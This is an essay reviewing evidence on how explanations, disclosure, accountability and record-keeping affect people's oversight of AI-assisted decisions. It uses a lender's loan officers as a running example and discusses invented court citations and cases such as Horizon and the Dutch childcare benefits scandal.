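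When explanations make outputs easier to check, people may also just accept the outputs faster. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists looked for eye damage caused by diabetes. They worked faster with explained predictions than with unexplained predictions or none. The explanations added little to overall accuracy, but on mild cases, predictions clearly improved accuracy over working alone only when they came with explanations. Early damage is easy to overlook, so pointing to the right part of the image should help most in these cases. With only six doctors, this is only a promising sign, and they may have saved time on the other images by checking faster or by checking less often.

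### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept an answer. In the simplest design, a person must commit to an answer before seeing the system's. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this design and two others on people choosing ingredients to lower the carbohydrates in a meal. According to Spillner and colleagues, the forcing designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less, which is a practical problem because employees find ways around software that annoys them.

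Later results suggest that answering first isn't enough to keep people from accepting the system's mistakes. Everyone in the loan study by He and colleagues answered first, and those who then saw explanations still gave up most of their right answers when the system was wrong. One chatbot in the study also reminded people of the facts they had first relied on and compared these with the model's. Its users kept their right answers 26 percent of the time, no better than the 29 percent for people who had the dashboard.

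Answering before seeing the system's advice can also make people less likely to accept good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped when they came afterwards. A hospital that makes doctors commit to a diagnosis first may therefore catch more of the system's mistakes but correct fewer of the doctors' own. Whether this reduces errors overall depends on whether the system or the doctors are wrong more often.

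Designs that make people compare alternatives, rather than just look at a heatmap, have had better results, although only in small studies. Both safety improvements in the review by Ud Din and colleagues came from such designs. One showed ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and their sense of when to trust the system. The other showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent.

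For our lender, this suggests hiding the score until the officer has recorded her own view, then showing her facts from the file that count for and against the recommendation. If the model recommends refusal because of missed payments, she would also see that the applicant has paid on time for the past 11 months. No experiment described here has tested this exact arrangement on loan officers, so the lender would have to test it itself.

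### How a lender could test its own reviewers

If officers record a view before they see the score, the lender's log will contain their answers from before and after, which is most of what the lender needs to calculate the two rates. But the lender won't have the right answer for the applicants it refused, because it never finds out whether they would have repaid.

The lender can get around this by planting test files among the real ones. These could be copies of old applications whose correct treatment is already known, with names changed and an error added, such as an income with a digit missing. Some of the files should have a correct score, because otherwise officers could do well by rejecting everything. It would then show explanations with half the files and compare how often officers catch the errors with and without them.

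Such a test needs more files than most of the experiments above had. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 40 percent in the share of errors caught, the lender would need about 360 planted errors with explanations and another 360 without. A lender with 30 officers could do this in a year by giving each officer one of each kind per month.

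## Do explanations and disclosure lead people to trust AI when they should?

A lender can plant test files to see what its officers do with the model's advice. Many researchers instead ask people how much they trust a system. The answers are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help even though it might not. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the system's advice. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and includes how often it is right. An officer with three hundred scores to check may accept them even if she distrusts the model. A trust rating also doesn't show whether people can tell good advice from bad, as Raees and Papangelis point out.

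An explanation can raise people's trust in AI without helping them decide which model to trust. Suppose people rate their trust in two credit models out of five. One model is right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, but people can't tell them apart and give both a 3. One kind of explanation raises both ratings to 4. Another raises the better model's rating to 4 and lowers the worse model's to 2. Only the second helps people choose between the models. But it leaves average trust at 3, so in a study that reported only the average, the first explanation would look like a success and the second would look useless.

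### A weak correlation

The largest attempt to combine the research is *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, a meta-analysis of 90 studies by Atf and Lewis (2025). They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They call this "moderate" in their summary and "weak" in their results, and "weak" is the better word. Of 100 people who found a system more explainable than average, roughly 56 would also trust it more than average, compared with 50 if there were no relationship.

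The results varied far more than chance would explain. The spread that Atf and Lewis report implies that the true correlation is about zero in some settings and nearly 0.4 in others, so the average is a poor guide to what explanations would do at a particular bank.

Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation. They may not all have measured the same thing. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of trust in medical AI. Only 15 of them defined trust, and no two used the same definition.

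A correlation across such studies also can't show that explanations cause trust. Someone who likes a system may rate it highly on everything, and careful developers may build systems that are both better explained and more accurate. Experiments that give explanations to some people at random avoid this problem, but the combined figure mixes them with surveys. Even if explanations cause trust, the figure doesn't show whether that trust was warranted.

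Trust can also depend on who built a tool. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that tracked their carbon emissions. The residents appreciated the detailed account of how it worked, but they trusted it largely because researchers rather than a company had built it.

### Empty and misleading explanations

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues described reasons that carry no real information as "placebic". An irrelevant citation is a modern example. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw answers without citations, while others saw answers with one or five. For some of those shown citations, the software replaced the real ones with random citations from other people's questions.

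Citations raised trust even when they were random, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one. People checked the citations, by hovering over them to see the web address, for only 193 of 1,976 answers. When they checked random ones, they trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers without citations (7.55 compared with 7.73). Checking may have shown them that the citations were irrelevant, but people who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to check.

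An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 experts judged a model that used race and gender. Those who saw that it did were unwilling to trust it, but those who saw explanations omitting race and gender tended to trust it, despite a clear warning that the explanations showed only correlations.

A more recent experiment tested the kinds of explanation that chatbots now give. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong, and the participants generally didn't know enough to solve the problems themselves. Each group had 25 people. The last column below follows from the rates Palod and colleagues published.

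| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and full reasoning persuade people without informing them. The table supports a more favorable view of these explanations, because most of the additional answers people accepted were right. But neither kind of explanation led people to reject more wrong answers. Arguments on both sides did, although each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of six points could easily be chance.

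By contrast, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports an experiment in which explanations never raised people's stated trust. They lowered it for the most accurate system, and people distrusted a bad system whatever explanation it came with. These participants were labelling the material themselves, so they could probably see when the system was wrong, whereas Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who couldn't. Empty explanations are therefore likely to be most persuasive to people who, like our loan applicant, have no other way to judge an output.

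### What happens when people admit to using AI

Disclosing the use of AI can lower people's trust in whoever used it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona tested the effects of disclosure in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Disclosure lowered trust every time, according to the university's account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16 percent less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 percent less. Milder wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed it, didn't prevent the drop.

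*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a smaller follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, looked at why disclosure lowers trust. In the study, 94 people read a letter in which a warehouse director dismissed an employee. People who learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less than the others did (an average rating of 2.38, compared with 2.81). They also thought that his way of working was less normal and that he was less committed and less sincere.

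This drop isn't clearly a mistake, because a director's use of a chatbot to dismiss a colleague reveals something about the director. But it reveals little about whether the letter was accurate, so it is a poor reason to distrust the letter's contents.

Disclosing AI use can also lower people's trust in doctors. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults invented advertisements for family doctors. On a five-point scale, people rated a doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.62 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis, and 3.66 when it said the doctor used AI only for administration. Using AI for paperwork has almost nothing to do with a doctor's medical skill, so people seem to have reacted to the mention of AI itself.

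Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, could separate the effect of the label from that of the text. They surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Each respondent read replies to questions from invented patients about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. Doctors wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote others, which doctors then reviewed. The researchers labelled replies as written by a person or by AI, sometimes falsely, or gave no label.

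On a five-point scale, people were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with the doctors', and 0.13 points less satisfied with replies labelled as AI than with those labelled as human. The label had about the same effect whoever wrote the reply, so these figures suggest that people would still be about 0.17 points more satisfied with an honestly labelled AI reply than with an honestly labelled human one. The label's effect is also small in practice, since 78 percent were satisfied with replies labelled as AI and 82 percent with those labelled as human. However, satisfaction isn't the same as trust, and the AI's replies were longer and more detailed, which patients may like whether or not the advice is better.

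Disclosure doesn't always lower trust. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* notes that some earlier experiments found no loss of trust when AI only supported a doctor. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study in which disclosure made research abstracts seem more trustworthy. Without it, readers speculated about whether AI had written the text. An honest statement may reassure people who already suspect AI was used.

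### The incentive to keep quiet

When people are trusted less for disclosing that they used AI, they have a reason to hide it. Suppose a designer expects to lose 20 points of a client's trust by disclosing it, and 50 points if someone else exposes it. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, a designer who hides it loses 5 points on average. Hiding it preserves more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 40 percent.

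An institution that doesn't disclose its use of AI takes a risk, because being found out later damages trust in it more than disclosing at the outset. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025), a study of public health messages with 1,500 participants, found that disclosure at the outset made a message less credible, and people retained 17 percent less of its information. However, it preserved the institution's credibility, while a later revelation substantially damaged the source's trustworthiness. People who weren't told didn't suspect AI in these professional-quality messages, so an institution might still reasonably expect not to be found out.

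In academic publishing, rules alone don't seem to get researchers to disclose AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 70 percent of 5,114 journals had AI policies, most of which required disclosure. They examined the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023, and only 76 disclosed AI use. AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with policies as in those without.

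Supporters of mandatory disclosure can reply that a voluntary system penalizes people who are honest about using AI. If everyone had to disclose it, people who hide their use would no longer gain an advantage. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that the penalty might then shrink, since it starts with the feeling that using AI is unusual. Cavalier and colleagues also argue, regardless of the effect on trust, that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that hiding it would worsen an existing imbalance of power. *From AI labels to trust* argues that a fall in trust may be appropriate if people had assumed more human involvement than there was.

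A disclosure mandate only works if someone can enforce it. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a content platform, such as YouTube or Facebook, that requires creators to label AI content. The platform can't detect every violation, so some creators still hide their use of AI. The mandate serves the platform best when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheap to make, and it leaves creators as a group worse off. The model assumes that viewers rate labelled content lower, so it can't show whether they would stop once labels became common.

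Disclosure rules should be easier to enforce at hospitals and lenders than at journals. Software that drafts replies to patients can log each draft, so an inspector can compare the log with the labels that patients saw. In the designer's terms, this could raise the chance of exposing undisclosed AI use well above 40 percent. A journal has no log of how an author wrote a paper and must rely on unreliable detection software. This is a good reason to make disclosure mandatory first for organisations that already keep such records, as some laws on adverse decisions do.

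A label still gives people little basis for deciding whether to trust an AI output. A patient who sees one learns that AI wrote the reply, but not how often such replies are wrong or whether a doctor checked this one.

### What would make trust follow reliability?

Publishing error rates could help people decide which AI systems to trust. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market. Over ten rounds, participants worked on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and could hand each decision to one of several AI systems, some of them bad. Accuracy scores helped participants avoid the bad systems, and the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. The scores helped less when most of the systems were bad.

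People were slower to use the good systems, even when they had all the information they needed to choose well. One group saw each system's accuracy and the quality of its data. They avoided the bad systems but handed only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. As a result, they earned about 20 percent less than they could have by always using those systems. Showing people error rates can evidently keep them from trusting a bad system and still leave them reluctant to trust a good one.

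A system can also show how confident it is in each answer. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 people questions about meals for someone with diabetes and compared six kinds of help. People who saw the AI's confidence made more accurate decisions, although their trust ratings didn't change significantly. Another group, who saw a running record of how well they and the AI had done, improved less, and that improvement could have been due to chance. Both results are tentative because each group had only 18 people. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions.

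There is even less evidence about visible corrections, since none of these experiments showed people a history of mistakes that an organisation had found and fixed. Such a history would be hard to interpret. If a lender announces that it reversed 40 refusals this year, compared with 10 last year, its model may have got worse or its staff may have got better at finding errors. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many refusals the lender checked. If it checked 100 last year and 1,000 this year, the error rate fell from 10 percent to 4 percent, provided it chose them at random both times.

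Evidence from other industries suggests that publishing results can change behaviour. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and customers to choose cleaner ones. They also cite research on public report cards for health care, which influenced patients' choices but led some providers to select their patients by risk. A lender could similarly turn away applicants whose files are hard to score before running the model on them. A published error rate would therefore need to include a count of the people the lender turned away.

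## Does making a named person answerable lead to more careful checking?

Explanations do little to help a loan officer catch the model's mistakes, so a lender might instead tell her she will have to answer for every score she accepts. Psychologists have studied this kind of pressure since the 1980s and found that it improves judgment only under fairly narrow conditions.

### Who asks, when, and about what

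In 1999 Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments to someone. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) summarizes their finding that, in most situations, accountability helped most when people learned of it before deciding and didn't know what their audience thought. Tetlock said in an interview with Beck (2017), *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. For accountability to help, he said, people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already done.

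*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, a 1989 experiment, tested three predictions about how people respond to being held accountable. The first was that people who know their audience's view move towards it. The second was that people who don't know it, and haven't committed themselves, look for objections to their own reasoning. The third was that people who have already committed themselves concentrate on defending what they did. Our loan officer might therefore approve more loans if she knows her manager wants fewer refusals, and defend the refusal of our applicant if someone questions it months later, without checking the score more carefully in either case.

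Wilkins points out that real audiences are seldom unknown. A lender could approximate an unknown audience by having an auditor from outside a loan officer's department pick a few of the officer's files at random each week. The officer would know beforehand that someone might ask about any file, but not what answer the auditor hoped to hear.

The lender also has to decide whether to judge how the officer worked or how her decisions turned out. Judging outcomes can be unfair, because a careful officer may approve a borrower who then loses his job, and it encourages manipulation. Tetlock and Mellers's *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* describes managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year. They produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying early for services, at a cost to the company. But judging only the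 process can turn checking into a routine performed to impress superiors. A lender could judge both by asking officers how they checked a file and testing whether they catch planted errors.

Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without reducing the total. If the lender requires a written reason when an officer overrules the score but not when she accepts it, she will probably overrule fewer scores, including fewer wrong ones, because accepting them is less trouble. Many organisations would find this rule natural, but it discourages reviewers from correcting wrong scores, which is what they are employed to do.

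### Students, pilots and faulty prompts

A simulated flight task gives a good idea of how much people miss when nobody holds them accountable. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

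On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while those without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Overall, the aid still raised the number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

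Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability on this kind of task in 2000. Holding students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced both kinds of error. The experiment suited accountability well because students who checked the gauges could be sure of finding the right answer, and they had little to gain from guessing what the experimenter wanted to hear.

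*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit. Fifty-two students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

The evidence from professionals is weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights containing automation failures. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Either way, lenders should be cautious about expecting the students'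 results from experienced loan officers, who already know their work matters.

### Higher stakes and paid effort

More recent experiments have varied what people stand to gain or lose rather than whether they must justify a decision. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 people diagnosed an invented disease in pictures of virtual creatures, with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 pictures. One group heard that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other heard that it was life-threatening and that they would lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell too low.

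The second group took longer over each picture but made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. Johnson suggests that people who are unsure of their own judgment may defer to the AI under pressure. In the low-stakes group, those who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it. In the high-stakes group, the published estimates imply that taking longer made almost no difference. The study was small, and both groups rated the task as equally important, so it is weak evidence about people facing real consequences. But it shows why a threat may fail, since worrying about the score won't help the officer if she can't tell from the file whether it is wrong.

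Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, studied a different problem, which is that checking takes effort. They show that a rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever:

chance the AI is right ≥ chance she is right − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose an officer gains 1 point for a right decision, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.2 points in effort if she works through a file herself. She is right 80 percent of the time when she does the work, and the model is right 75 percent of the time. Accepting the model's answer earns her an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 points, while doing the work earns her 0.80 − 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.40. She therefore accepts the model's answer, even though the lender gets five more wrong decisions per hundred. If the reward and penalty both triple, accepting earns her 1.5 points and doing the work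 earns her 1.6, so she does the work. This result depends on her effort making her right more often than the model, which may not have been true of Johnson's participants.

Holstein and colleagues then tested bonuses for effort. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned a flat reward for right answers. The other two earned a smaller reward plus a bonus for answering correctly by themselves, which one group could earn on every image and the other only when the AI was unsure.

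| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to answer alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Right overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The bonus on every image made people look independent without making them more accurate. Some who gave the AI's answer may have honestly agreed with it, but others admitted that they were collecting the bonus. The targeted bonus helped most where people had something to add, but it raised overall accuracy by only one point, and people found the work more demanding.

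A lender that rewards officers for recording an independent view could get the same empty compliance. It would probably do better to give them more time on files where the model's confidence is low, and to reward them for catching planted errors.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers already answer personally for their court filings. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, and the judge can impose sanctions if they don't. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would warn other lawyers, but he later called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025).

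Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of court decisions about filings that contain AI-invented material. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. Earlier totals appear in eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

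| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total keeps rising, but the pace has been roughly steady since December 2025. Even a faster rise wouldn't show that sanctions fail, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers now prepare with AI. Suppose they file 100,000 such briefs one year and 1 percent contain an invented case, which makes 1,000 bad briefs. If they file 400,000 the next year and the share falls to 0.5 percent, the number of bad briefs doubles to 2,000 even though lawyers have become more careful.

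Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the increase, because it would also have turned up more cases from earlier years. But the database includes a case only if a court or tribunal has discussed the use of AI, as Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*, and courts rarely re-examine briefs in closed cases. The database also includes people who represented themselves, who have no professional licence to lose.

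Courts could get better evidence by running citation-checking software on a random sample of filings every year. They could calculate the share containing invented cases, separately for filings by lawyers and by people representing themselves. A court that increased its sanctions could compare its results with those of courts that didn't.

Reported sanctions range from a few thousand dollars to the loss of a case. In Massachusetts, a federal judge barred a lawyer from representing his clients in an insurance dispute and ordered him to pay costs of up to $10,000 (Law360, *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). A New York judge ended a lawyer's case and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his use of AI (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In Canada, a lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs to the Law Society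 of Ontario. An expert said that no court or tribunal in Canada had ordered a higher figure, according to *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026), a Law Times article. News outlets probably report the more severe penalties more often.

Some judges also require a separate certificate. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked what the AI wrote. Florida has since amended its court rules so that filings must include verification that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

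These certificates add little to lawyers' existing duties, but they could help by specifying a task that a lawyer must do before filing. Lawyers might also sign them as a formality, without doing the task. To find out whether the certificates help, researchers would need to compare filings in courts with and without the requirement.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a filing that cited real cases but included invented quotations. A certificate that the cases existed would have been true. After learning that the quotations were fake, the lawyer submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. He led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had rules on using AI and had given training to over 200 staff. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not sanction the firm.

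### A signature without control

Ben Green argued in 2022 that requiring a person to oversee an algorithm can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they required oversight that, according to the evidence, people can't reliably provide. A required signature may then make a bad system look acceptable. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use the system.

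Working conditions can make even a capable person's signature a formality. Tech Policy Press's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets lead people to accept outputs routinely instead of scrutinizing them. Our loan officer has 300 scores to check in a day, which would take 20 hours at the four minutes she spent on our applicant's file.

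The person who signs may also take the blame for failures that others caused. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, a human operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. This differs from a responsibility gap, where nobody seems to deserve the blame.

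Experiments in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility* (2022) suggest that outside observers may overestimate how much a user contributed to a result and blame users who were right to trust the system. If a model is much better than a loan officer at judging loans, she should usually accept its scores. Some of those scores will still be wrong, and a manager who looks only at those files could easily think she was careless.

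Forums can avoid this by asking what the person could have done. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules with a brief that contained AI-invented authorities, but sanctioned only two (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The third, the local lawyer, said he received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge's approach seems fair to him. But if courts always excused last-minute signatures, lawyers would have a reason to arrange them, so a court should also ask why he agreed to sign.

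### What a reviewer needs

These criticisms are strongest when a reviewer lacks the means to do the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites an account by Sterz and colleagues in which effective oversight requires the power to intervene, the knowledge to see when to do so, control over one's own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. A tired officer lacks the necessary self-control, and a bored one may lack the motivation.

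Careful checking can be hard. Faas and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of student tests, and gave them 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to grade wrongly.

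Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these conditions by requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to suitable people. For lending, both duties begin in December 2027.

| What the reviewer needs | For our loan officer | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Few enough files to read each one properly | No explicit requirement, though deployers must provide "necessary support" |
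| Information | The applicant's file and the model's known weaknesses | Article 14: she must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
| Competence | Experience of lending and practice in spotting the model's errors | Article 26: competence and training |
| Authority | Power to overrule the score without being penalised for it | Article 14: ability to disregard or reverse the output; Article 26: authority |
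| A reason to check | An auditor who may ask about any file | No requirement that she answer to anyone |

The lack of any requirement to give officers enough time is a serious weakness, because even an officer with every other advantage can do little in 15 seconds. California's test of human involvement requires the reviewer to analyse other relevant information, which at least implies that she has time to read it.

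Article 14 also requires developers to enable reviewers to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Skitka's students show that awareness isn't enough. They underestimated how often the aid's instructions were right, putting it at 82 percent instead of the true 94 percent, yet still followed most of the wrong ones. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, likewise warn that knowledgeable users can make obvious errors, and recommend changing training, system design and procedures.

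For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses by police and border authorities. This should help if each person examines the images. But each may assume that the other will catch any mistake, and in the Delaware case three lawyers failed to keep invented legal authorities out of a brief.

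A reviewer who sees one file at a time will miss some problems. If the model gives young borrowers slightly low scores, each refusal might look reasonable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes checking individual outputs from monitoring results over weeks or months, and both from enforcing legal and contractual duties. For our lender, this means naming one person to answer for accepting a score, another for monitoring the model across all applicants, and a senior manager for the cutoff and the number of files each officer has to check.

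The lender can then plant errors in the files to test whether its officers have what they need to catch them. If officers catch many more errors with 50 files a day than with 300, the manager who set the workload should answer for the difference. If they catch few errors even with 50, the lender shouldn't present their signatures as a safeguard.

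## Do records lead to errors being found and put right?

A lender can plant errors to learn how many mistakes its officers miss. For a wronged applicant to get a mistake corrected, someone has to notice that the decision might be wrong, get the record, contest the decision and receive a proper hearing. The lender then has to fix the fault for everyone else it affected. If half the wronged applicants who reached each of the first four steps got past it, only one in 16 would win a correction. The other 15 would depend entirely on the lender fixing the fault for everyone.

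Official inquiries and court judgments have examined four failures in enough detail to show where the process of using records to find and correct errors fails. The four cases involved very different technology. Robodebt was a simple calculation, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning risk model, the UK Post Office used ordinary accounting software, and Tesla sold a car that could partly drive itself.

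| Case | Record that could reveal the fault | Who held it | What forced a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Tribunal rulings and the government's own legal advice | Welfare departments | A Federal Court case in 2019 |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Families' files, risk scores and an internal legal memo | Tax authority | Journalists, members of parliament and a change of course by the courts in 2019 |
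| Post Office Horizon, UK | The supplier's log of known errors | Fujitsu | A lawsuit by 555 claimants, decided in 2019 |
| *Benavides v. Tesla*, US | Data from the crashed car | Tesla, with a recoverable copy in the car's computer | The claimants' experts, who recovered the data in 2024 |

In all four cases the record already existed, so a duty to keep records would not have been enough.

### Families who could not see the case against them

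From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a model to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that one of the risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The staff who reviewed an application didn't learn why the model had given it a high score, so they couldn't have explained the score to the family.

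Families noticed when their benefits stopped, but they couldn't find out what the authority suspected them of. When some parents obtained their files in 2019, they found that officials had blacked out much of the text. The authority demanded tens of thousands of euros from some families over small mistakes, such as a missing signature, because it read the law as requiring full repayment whenever a parent couldn't account for every cost.

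Better records would not have solved the whole problem, because the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Before then, a family could have lost even with a complete file showing that it had made only a small mistake.

Some people inside the government had seen the problem much earlier. In March 2017 a legal adviser at the tax authority wrote a memo concluding that the authority had wronged one group of families and should compensate them. The authority set the memo aside. That August the National Ombudsman recommended compensation for about 230 families. The public learned of the memo only in 2020, after reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament had spent years asking questions. A parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that December, and the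 government resigned a month later.

### When the court believes the computer

Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, recorded the transactions at British post office branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office made the subpostmasters who ran the branches pay, and prosecuted hundreds of them for offences such as theft and false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases the Post Office and other prosecutors brought using Horizon data.

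These subpostmasters suffered because of computer records. Until 2000, anyone who relied on computer evidence in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Subpostmasters therefore needed evidence of a fault, but they had no access to the log of known errors, which Fujitsu kept.

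One bug shows how hard it was to find such evidence from inside a branch. In 2015 a subpostmaster tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen seemed to freeze, so she pressed the key repeatedly, and each press recorded another £8,000. Horizon recorded £32,000 in total, which left her £24,000 short in its accounts. Fujitsu then looked for other cases and found that the bug had affected 88 branches since 2010, but each subpostmaster would have seen only their own unexplained shortfall.

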